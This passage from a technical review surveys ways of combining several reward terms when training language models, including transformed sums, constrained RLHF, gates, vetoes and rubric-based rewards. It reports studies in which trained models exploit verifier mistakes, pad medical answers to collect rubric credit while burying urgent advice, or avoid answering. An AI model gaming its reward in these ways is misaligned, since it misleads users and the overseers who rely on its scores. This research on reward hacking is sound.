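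A single number is more restrictive when the goal concerns a policy's averages, or totals that build up over many steps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, which is what "Markovian" means here. They prove that if such a reward ranks all policies as some multi-objective goal does, then a weighted sum of the terms ranks them that way too. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out four natural goals:

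- Strict priority among the terms' averages.
- Maximising the lowest average.
- Maximising the number of averages that reach a threshold.
- Maximising one average while keeping another above a threshold.

Their intuition comes from the example of an agent that can collect one unit of either of two rewards at each step. To maximise the smaller total, the agent should take whichever reward it has collected less of so far, but its current situation may not show which one that is.

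Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one and the reward must also compare the imperfect ones. A scalar reward can still make any single policy optimal if that policy always acts the same way in the same situation. Standard RLHF also treats a whole answer as one step, so a developer can use min(*h*, *s*) as an ordinary reward for each answer. Training then maximises the average of the per-answer minimums, which the theorem allows, whereas the objective it excludes is the minimum of the average *h* and the average *s*.

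Even a plain sum can fail when its objectives discount the future at different rates. Suppose an agent gives two people equal weight, but each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for the patient person and 0.5 for the impatient one. Three steps ahead, the patient person's reward counts 5.8 times as much (0.729 against 0.125). If the agent goes back to equal weights when it reaches that step, it will abandon its own plan. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that agents with several objectives or several principals probably need rewards that depend on the past. It proposes that the agent track one extra quantity per objective.

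Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one average while keeping another at or above a limit can violate two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, independence and continuity. In an invented example, suppose we want the most helpfulness with an average safety score of at least 0. Option A has helpfulness 1 and safety 0, and option B has helpfulness 3 and safety −1. We choose A because B breaks the limit. Now mix each of them equally with option C, which has helpfulness 0 and safety 1. The mixture with A averages 0.5 on both terms, and the mixture with B averages 1.5 on helpfulness and 0 on safety. Both mixtures meet the limit and the one with B is more helpful, so our preference reverses.

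The example could mean that independence is too strict a condition for goals, but I think it counts at least as much against limits on averages, which let a chatbot make up for dangerous answers by being overcautious elsewhere. A different objection concerns values that have no common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can express only goals that exclude such values. Changing the formula for combining the terms doesn't answer that objection.

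### What replaces the weights

All the alternatives below need value judgements, but most of them replace a judgement about rates of exchange with one about thresholds.

| Rule | How it scores an answer or policy | What developers have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid sum | Adds terms that level off above a reference score | What is good enough on each term |
| Concave transform | Adds terms whose gains shrink above a threshold | Where gains start to matter less, and how much a shortfall costs |
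| Constraint | Maximises one term within a limit on another | How much average harm is acceptable |
| Minimum | Takes the lowest term | Which scores on different terms are equally bad |
| Lexicographic order | Uses lower terms only to break ties | Which term comes first, and what counts as a tie |
| Gate or product | Counts some terms only if another passes | What an answer must pass before its other merits count |
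| Veto | Cancels a merit when it detects a fault | Which faults cancel which merits |

### Transforming terms before adding them

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each reward model's score first:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The reference score *r*^ref is the score of an answer that is just good enough on that term. As in the Bradley–Terry model, σ of the new answer's score minus *r*^ref is the probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference answer. If the judgements on different terms are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every term.

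Suppose both reference scores are 0, and two answers score (4, −2) and (1, 1). Both raw sums are 2. The transformed scores of the first answer are −0.02 and −2.13, a total of −2.15. The second answer gets −0.31 twice, a total of −0.63. The probabilities of being good on both terms are 0.12 for the first answer and 0.53 for the second. In the first answer, a small gain on the weak term raises the transformed total about 49 times as much as the same gain on the strong term, whereas either gain would raise the raw sum equally.

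A transformed term can never exceed zero, which limits how much a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. An answer that scores −2 on harmlessness can't total more than −2.13 however helpful it is, so its total is always lower than that of an answer that scores 1 on both terms. But the formula still adds the transformed terms, so it can't represent the preferences in the dosage example. It also gives the same average to two models that have the same distribution of scores on each term but differ in which scores occur together.

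Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted an answer as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both terms. Transformed sums clearly beat the best of nine weightings of the raw scores, and they also did better when the researchers picked the best of several sampled answers instead of training the model. Training on a single transformed term also led to fewer shortcuts, such as formatting everything as a list or telling people to see a therapist. The comparison is fair in that the raw sum had tuned weights, but success meant being good on both terms, which is what the transformation aims for, and the answers were scored by a reward model trained on the same kind of votes.

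The method depends heavily on its reference scores. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues based them on variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they estimated the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. In a test on helpfulness, replacing these estimates with zero for every prompt made the results worse than using no transformation. This is expected because a score of zero means different things on different prompts. The independence assumption can also fail, for instance if people who find an answer offensive are less willing to call it helpful.

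Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a concave function from economics, one whose gains shrink as the score rises:

$$u(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & r>\tau\\[2mm] b\,(r-\tau) & r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

τ is the threshold, γ sets how quickly gains shrink above it, and *b* sets the cost of falling below it. At γ = 1 the upper line becomes log(*r* − τ + 1). The researchers chose γ = 1, *b* = 2 and τ = 0, and transformed only harmlessness. With these settings, the answer with helpfulness 4 and harmlessness −2 scores 4 − 4 = 0, and (1, 1) scores 1.69. But helpfulness has no ceiling, so an answer at (6, −2) scores 2 and wins. Compensation has become more expensive but is still possible.

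They trained a model with two billion parameters and had a larger model compare it with one trained on the plain sum. Leaving out ties, the judge preferred the transformed version 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The settings mattered a great deal:

| Settings | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, *b* = 2 (chosen) | 75% | 55% | 52% |
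| γ = 1, *b* = 1 | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| γ = 0, *b* = 2 | 65% | 52% | 60% |

In the middle row, the model avoided answering. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose their settings by the equally weighted average of the two win rates, which is itself a weighted sum. On the test data, that average is 63.5% for the chosen settings and 62.5% for the last row. If ties count as half a win, the last row leads by 58% to 56.5%. The transformation had tuned settings while the plain sum had fixed equal weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the transformation beats a well-weighted sum.

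### Limits with an adjustable price

A constraint lets developers say how much harm they will accept instead of how much helpfulness a unit of harm is worth. Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, trains one reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c]\le d$$

where *r* is helpfulness, *c* is the cost and *d* is the limit. Training replaces the limit with a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts that price as it goes:

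$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\mathbb{E}[c]-d)\big)$$

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises when average cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls, possibly to zero, when average cost is below the limit. The policy still trains on a weighted sum at each step, but the algorithm sets the weight.

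This can make λ unstable. Suppose one answer has helpfulness 1 and cost 1, another has 0 on both, and the average cost may be at most 0.2. The best policy within the limit gives the helpful answer 20% of the time. But the weighted sum is highest when the policy always gives that answer if λ is below 1, and when it never does if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every mix of the two answers scores the same. A KL penalty helps by making the policy change gradually with λ. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the policy gives the helpful answer 20% of the time when λ is about 1.14.

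The limit applies to the average, so one answer with a cost of 9 and nine answers with a cost of −1 average zero and meet a limit of zero. Developers also need to know where to set the limit. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier form of constrained RLHF found its thresholds by querying the ground truth, which reward models are meant to replace. An agent that acts over many steps may also reach a threshold and later fall below it, so, as Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain, a single reward that expresses the threshold can only be given at the end of the task. The agent then gets no feedback on its individual steps.

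### Minimum and strict priority

The minimum, *R* = min(*r*₁, …, *r_K*), doesn't let a high score on one term make up for a low score on another. It needs no weights, but the terms must share a common scale. If developers doubled every helpfulness score, harmlessness would be the lowest term more often and would decide more comparisons. The rule also ignores every term but the lowest, so it ranks (0.45, 0.45) above (0.44, 1), although most people would probably give up 0.01 on one term for 0.55 on the other. A noisy scorer can decide the result whenever its term is lowest. And if no answer can satisfy one criterion, such as citing a source that doesn't exist, every answer gets the same minimum and the prompt gives GRPO no learning signal.

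A lexicographic order compares answers on the most important term first and uses the next only to break ties. If safety ranks above helpfulness, the smallest gain in safety outweighs any loss of helpfulness. Scores from a reward model almost never tie, so the lower terms would hardly ever count. In practice, developers need a threshold above which they treat the first term as satisfied, or a margin within which they treat two scores as equal.

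With pass-or-fail terms, a sum can produce the same order if all the lower terms together are worth less than one pass on the higher term. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses this idea to train search agents. It scores the final answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a known answer, then adds 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right documents. A fully correct answer therefore always beats a completely wrong one. But a partly correct answer can beat a better one, since an answer scoring 0.4 with full progress totals 0.65, while one scoring 0.6 with no progress stays at 0.6. When all the answers in a group are equally good or bad, the bonus still provides a training signal, but its weight cancels out, as the length weight did under GRPO.

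### Gates and vetoes

A gate makes one term a condition for another. The simplest version multiplies the two, so if one term scores correctness, a wrong answer gets zero however well it reads. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PAPO* on mathematics, with a checker that scored the final answer 0 or 1 and an AI judge that scored the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. The accuracy figures below are for a set of olympiad problems.

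Training on the reasoning score alone reached 44.0% accuracy at first, but then the answers grew longer and longer. Accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reasoning reward rose to its maximum. Multiplying the reasoning score by correctness prevented the collapse because wrong answers then received no reward. But it hardly improved on correctness alone, with a peak accuracy of 46.7% compared with 46.3%. The product is weak when a group's answers are all correct and have similar reasoning scores, because GRPO then has little to compare.

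Tan and colleagues got a better result with a gate followed by a sum. They computed the usual advantage from correctness, compared reasoning scores only among the correct answers, and added the two. Accuracy peaked at 51.3%, and the method won 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six tests. However, the sum can undo the priority that the gate seems to give to correctness. Suppose eight of sixteen answers are correct, and seven of those have perfect reasoning scores while the eighth scores 0.5. The eighth gets an advantage of about −1.51 and the wrong answers get −0.97, so training would discourage it more strongly than the wrong answers. The results suggest that such cases didn't do much harm overall.

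A gate can also depend on the prompt. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, penalised image generators for adding things the user hadn't asked for, but only when a classifier judged that the user wanted strict adherence. Applying the penalty only to those prompts, rather than to all prompts, raised the win rate against the untrained model from 60.5% to 64.2% with one preference reward and from 52.0% to 58.1% with another. The classifier's decisions matched those of two of the researchers on 89.5% of 400 prompts.

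The same work compares a veto with an added term directly. After the first round of training, the researchers found two recurring faults, garbled text and a drift towards photographic style when the user had asked for something else. They built detectors for both. In the veto version, *v* is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, and it changes the normalised preference score *z* to

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

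A faulty image with a preference score of 2 drops to 0, and one with −1 stays at −1. An image without faults gains nothing, so the model can't earn reward just by satisfying the detectors. In the additive version, passing the detectors is another reward term with a weight of 1. These are the win rates against the untrained model with each of the two preference rewards, according to a Gemini judge:

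| | Arena reward model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Detectors as an added term | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto did much better than the added term, and a second judge agreed. But it didn't beat leaving the detectors out. The veto did change what the model was good at, since clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, compared with 3% without detectors. Averaging the parameters of the model trained with the veto and the one trained without detectors gave the best results, at 66.0% and 62.6%. Ban and colleagues ran each version once and chose its best checkpoint using the same prompts they reported results on, so the small differences in the table mean little.

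This veto is also weaker than its name suggests, because it cancels only the preference score. The rest of the reward is still a sum, so an image with garbled text can rank first in its group if it matches the prompt well enough. A stricter veto would set the whole reward to the minimum, but then any good image that a detector wrongly flagged would also get the minimum.

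## Rubrics: rewarding an answer for each criterion it satisfies

Rubric training uses a weighted sum with many more terms than the rewards described so far, often twenty or thirty. Developers use it for questions whose answers no program can check, such as requests for medical advice. Before training, a person or a language model writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. During training, the policy writes a group of answers, and a verifier, also a language model, judges whether each answer meets each criterion. The training code adds the weights of the criteria an answer meets, divides by the total weight, and passes the result to GRPO as the reward.

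Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write this as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

where *c_j* is 1 if answer *y* to prompt *x* meets criterion *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. They call this explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge model reads the answer together with the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, so the developers never state how much one criterion counts against another.

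Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models use reference answers to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science prompts. One medical prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The two essential criteria in its rubric are to apply the standard dosing formula and to recommend about 150 units. The formula gives 780 units, so another criterion is to explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. Under explicit aggregation, an essential criterion counted 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9.

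They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Clinicians wrote its roughly 48,000 criteria and gave each a point value, which is negative for undesirable behaviour. An AI judge checks the criteria one by one. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the total positive points available, and the overall score is the average over conversations. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that recur across conversations, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

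HealthBench deducts points for a fault, while Gunjal and colleagues award points for avoiding one. If the weights are the same, the two scores differ only by an added constant and a scale factor, both the same for every answer to a given prompt, so training with GRPO works the same with either.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results. A model trained with it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on 1-to-10 ratings from a judge with no rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. In another experiment using HealthBench's own prompts, a model trained with no rubric scored 23.9%, one trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained with model-written rubrics based on reference answers scored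 35.9%.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded the main HealthBench results. If the policy had learned to exploit that model's mistakes, its score could have risen without its answers improving. The multiple-choice gains don't have this problem, but they are smaller.

### A critical criterion among minor ones

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and the rubric for the answer has one critical criterion and eight minor ones. The critical criterion, that the answer says clearly when to seek urgent care, has a weight of 5. The minor criteria, such as mentioning fluids and light clothing, have a weight of 1 each, so the total is 13. An answer that misses the critical criterion but meets all the others scores 8/13, or 0.62. An answer that meets the critical criterion and two others scores lower, at 7/13, or 0.54.

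The second answer would win if the critical criterion's weight were above 6. That criterion would need a weight above 8 to outweigh all eight minor criteria on its own, and far more in a rubric with thirty criteria.

The minor criteria can also be easier to learn. If the policy meets criterion *j* with probability *p_j*, its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

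Raising the probability of satisfying each of the eight minor criteria from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.25 to the average score, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 for the critical criterion adds only 0.04. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument about medical advice in general, where judging urgency correctly takes clinical reasoning that the model may lack, but adding a reminder to drink water is easy. The argument shows which answers the reward favours, but it doesn't prove that training will produce them.

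### When the verifier gives credit by mistake

The example so far assumes that the verifier judges every criterion correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. A panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same answers against the same criteria. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

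Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. They measured how many of these new credits were wrong:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all prompts and criteria, and *w* is the criterion's weight. *N* is 1 for a new credit, and *J* is 1 if all three panel judges reject it.

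| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, most of the new credit the model was receiving by the end of training was credit that no panel judge would have given. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in such credit.

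These percentages can overstate exploitation. New credits contain more errors than old ones even if the policy exploits nothing, because a random mistake by the verifier often appears as a new credit. The share of errors also rises when real progress slows, because fewer new credits are genuine. However, the measure is cautious, since it counts a credit as wrong only when all three judges reject it. The rewards are clearer evidence. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

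Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits into three types. The examples here are invented:

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%): the criterion asks for a drug and its dose, and the answer names only the drug.
- Treating something implied as stated (34.6%): the criterion asks the answer to say that a symptom is an emergency, and the verifier infers this from the answer's worried tone.
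- Imprecise matching (29.4%): the criterion asks for a particular blood test, and the answer recommends "some blood tests".

The first type occurred even though the grading instructions required the verifier to reject a criterion if any part was missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same. A better verifier therefore seems to make fewer errors, but of the same types.

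Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. A shrinking gap means the policy increasingly writes as if the rubric were in its prompt. This measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, though nothing in the training reward indicated a reason to stop.

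### When the rubric is met and the answer is worse

A better verifier didn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original medical model with the version trained using GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised the model's score for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered its scores for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

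The preference for the untrained model appeared in all four runs, though the stronger verifier reduced the fall in overall quality. The science model trained with GPT-OSS-120B came closest to parity, winning 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true or that penalise unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind that they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

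Rubrics are hard to make complete, because listing the facts an answer should contain is far easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. But this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't add the missing criteria and retrain, and they ran each configuration only once.

### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal by scoring the same medical answers on two parts of HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which training didn't use. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the usual weighted sum three times, with different random seeds. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness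 fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. One trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that message. One of these criteria requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. In another answer, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer could lose that advice, name one more relevant item, and still score higher. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by 1.1,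 more than either harmful edit did.

### Grouping criteria that belong together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

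*I_k* is the set of criteria in group *k*, *W_k* is their combined weight, and *q_i* is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion *i*. The product is 1 only when every *q_i* in the group is 1.

In the fever example, one group could contain the critical criterion and two minor ones, for a total weight of 7, and a second group the other six, for a total weight of 6. An answer that misses the critical criterion but meets the other eight scores 6/13, or 0.46. An answer that meets all of the first group and none of the second scores 0.54 and wins. But the rule is so strict that this answer would score 0 if the two minor criteria it meets were swapped with two from the second group.

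Grouping also means that a policy gains very little reward from improving on one criterion if it rarely meets the others. In a group of three independent criteria, raising the chance of meeting one by 10 percentage points raises the chance of meeting all three by 8.1 points if the policy meets each of the others 90% of the time, but by only 0.9 points if it meets each of them 30% of the time.

A language model also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs. "Grouped, same wording" groups the criteria without rewriting them or adding failure clauses.

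| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric (implicit) | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
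| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both measures, but it recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. It still sums across groups, so extra material can still earn reward. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times as long as the untrained model's. On the edit test, adding a name raised ProRubric's reward by 2.2 points and deleting the key advice lowered it by 2.2, so making both edits would still leave the reward unchanged. Implicit aggregation did about as well without any grouping.

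Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% but barely helped. This is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain the loss of appropriateness. Length may still contribute, because the shorter answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The KL penalty kept the policy close to where it started, which restored most of the appropriateness but removed most of the gain in coverage.

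The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria and stopped counting formatting and duplicate criteria. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would still have made up only about 38% of the positive total after this change. The test therefore shows that a moderate change in weights doesn't help, but not whether a much larger one would.

The best medical scores came from fine-tuning the same model, without reinforcement learning, on example answers that were each the best of six by rubric score. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, with coverage about level with ProRubric's. Choosing answers by rubric score therefore did no visible harm here, whereas training the policy to raise the score did. But outside this task, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a multiple-choice medical exam, while ProRubric lost 0.1.

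### Where the effect is weak or absent

In a separate test, a judge scored answers in four fields on the same general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material.

| Field | Change after training on the weighted sum | Change after training on ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

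Training on a weighted sum improved writing. Two judge models that compared answers without a rubric almost always preferred the trained writing model, and they also preferred the trained model in dialogue. But in science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in nearly every decided comparison, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90%. The trained science model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges seem to have given those qualities different weight.

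Part of the difference between fields comes from what the criteria ask for. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as much reward as adding real substance. In science, where a criterion might require a derivation, naming an item earned no detectable reward. In science, then, a model has to add real material to gain reward, but it can still add more than the user wanted. The rubrics also differed in length and in their use of negative weights, so the experiment can't separate the effects of field and rubric.

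Models judged the answers in both studies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's appropriateness scores agreed with physicians' labels slightly less well than physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect). The size of the medical result depended on the judge. The weighted sum lowered scores by 28.1 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 according to GPT-5.6-luna, and 8.2 according to a model from the same family as the training verifier. ProRubric's ranking is even less certain. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric to the untrained model, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model.

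### Missing criteria or the wrong sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the criteria that rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames adding up the scores for individual criteria. The best evidence for the second view is that grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness by 8.9 points in medicine. Missing criteria can't explain that gain, because the grouping added no new requirement.

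But the same study contains an experiment that supports the first view. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Comparing appropriateness with and without it separates the two explanations:

| | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

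Adding the criterion to the weighted sum gained 8.2 points, almost as much as regrouping with the same wording. Switching to ProRubric gained 10.8, and doing both gained 17.1, a little less than their sum, so the two faults seem largely separate. Fixing both still leaves the model 11 points below where it started. Coverage didn't fall in either case.

The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method, because it rewards nearly the same thing as the consensus criteria. That is a fair reason not to claim the gain as a general improvement. But the gain is also what the missing-criteria explanation predicts, since the score improved once the rubric included a quality it had left out. ProRubric's failure clauses make it even harder to separate the effect of missing criteria from the effect of how credit is combined. A clause against delaying urgent care changes how credit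 is combined, but it may also add a fault that the original list didn't mention.

The science results give the missing-criteria view more support. Regrouping the criteria without rewriting them, or giving one rating for the whole list, recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

Grouping may also make verifier errors more damaging. The most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was crediting a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it, and grouping turns a list of criteria into a few compound ones. Neither study measured how often this happens with ProRubric.

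### How much weights and negative criteria matter

*From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests the parts of a rubric separately, without training a policy. The rubrics come from Tencent's search engine Yuanbao, where they score sets of documents that an AI model will use to write an answer. The test took 2,000 pairs of document sets that people had compared and measured how often a reward model picked the set that people preferred.

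| Rubric | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| All weights equal | 79.0% |
| No detailed sub-criteria | 74.3% |
| No negative criteria | 72.8% |
| No rubric | 68.7% |

Removing the weights lowered the score by 0.3 percentage points, or about six pairs out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. Removing the negative criteria lowered it by 6.5 points, or about 130 pairs, which is more than half of the rubric's advantage over using no rubric. This fits the view that what a rubric penalises matters more than its exact weights, at least for search results.

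Gunjal and colleagues also found that weights mattered little. Their model scored 38.8% on HealthBench without importance labels and 37.2% with them. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model has difficulty predicting which mistakes another model will make, so the pitfalls it wrote may have been too vague to penalise anything. HealthBench may also have missed part of the benefit of pitfall criteria. By Mahmoud and colleagues' count, 76.1% of its weight rewards the presence of something, so a model gains relatively little by avoiding more faults.

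### Making some criteria essential

If one criterion really is a condition for the rest, developers can say so with a gate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, do this for questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional, score it between 0 and 1, and compute

$$R=m_{\text{content}}\cdot m_{\text{format}}\cdot\sum_k w_k s_k$$

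The first factor, *m*_content, is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Otherwise it is 1. The second factor is 0 for faults such as endless repetition. In the fever example, an answer that misses the critical criterion now scores 0 however many others it meets, and an answer that meets the critical criterion and two others still scores 0.54.

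With a gate, an answer scores zero if the verifier wrongly rejects even one essential criterion. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the essential criteria that an answer meets, and a rubric has three of them, a perfect answer scores zero about 14% of the time. Yu and colleagues reduce such errors by relying less on the model's judgement. When a criterion has a definite answer, a language model copies the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two.

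GRPO learns from differences between the scores in a group, so it gets no signal when every answer fails the gate. Yu and colleagues partly avoid this by rescaling each criterion's scores within the group before applying the gate. When all the answers fall short on a criterion but some are better than others, the best one gets 0.5, which counts as partly met and can pass the gate. This makes an "essential" criterion less strict on hard prompts than on easy ones.

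With three different training sets, their method raised the average score on 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewards from deterministic checks alone. The comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

Gates cover only one kind of dependence between criteria. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (*ExecRubrics*, 2026) point out that flat weighted lists also can't express alternatives, where either of two pieces of advice is enough, or overrides, where one fact changes what counts as good advice. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the rubric should reward other antibiotics and penalise an unqualified recommendation of amoxicillin. The researchers had language models translate written criteria into short computer programs that can contain such conditions.

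On a set of arguments, the best of these programs picked the one people preferred 91% of the time, compared with 76% for a language model applying the written criteria. On HealthBench the figures were 53% and 52%, barely better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 reached 64% without a rubric. Dhole and colleagues used the programs only to compare finished answers, and they warn that a policy trained against one could learn to trigger its checks without giving better advice.

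## What strong optimisation does to an incomplete score

A score that usually picks the better of two answers can still be a bad target for training. Tests on ordinary answers show only how well the score tracks quality among those answers. Training searches for the highest-scoring answers, which may be the ones the score gets wrong. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

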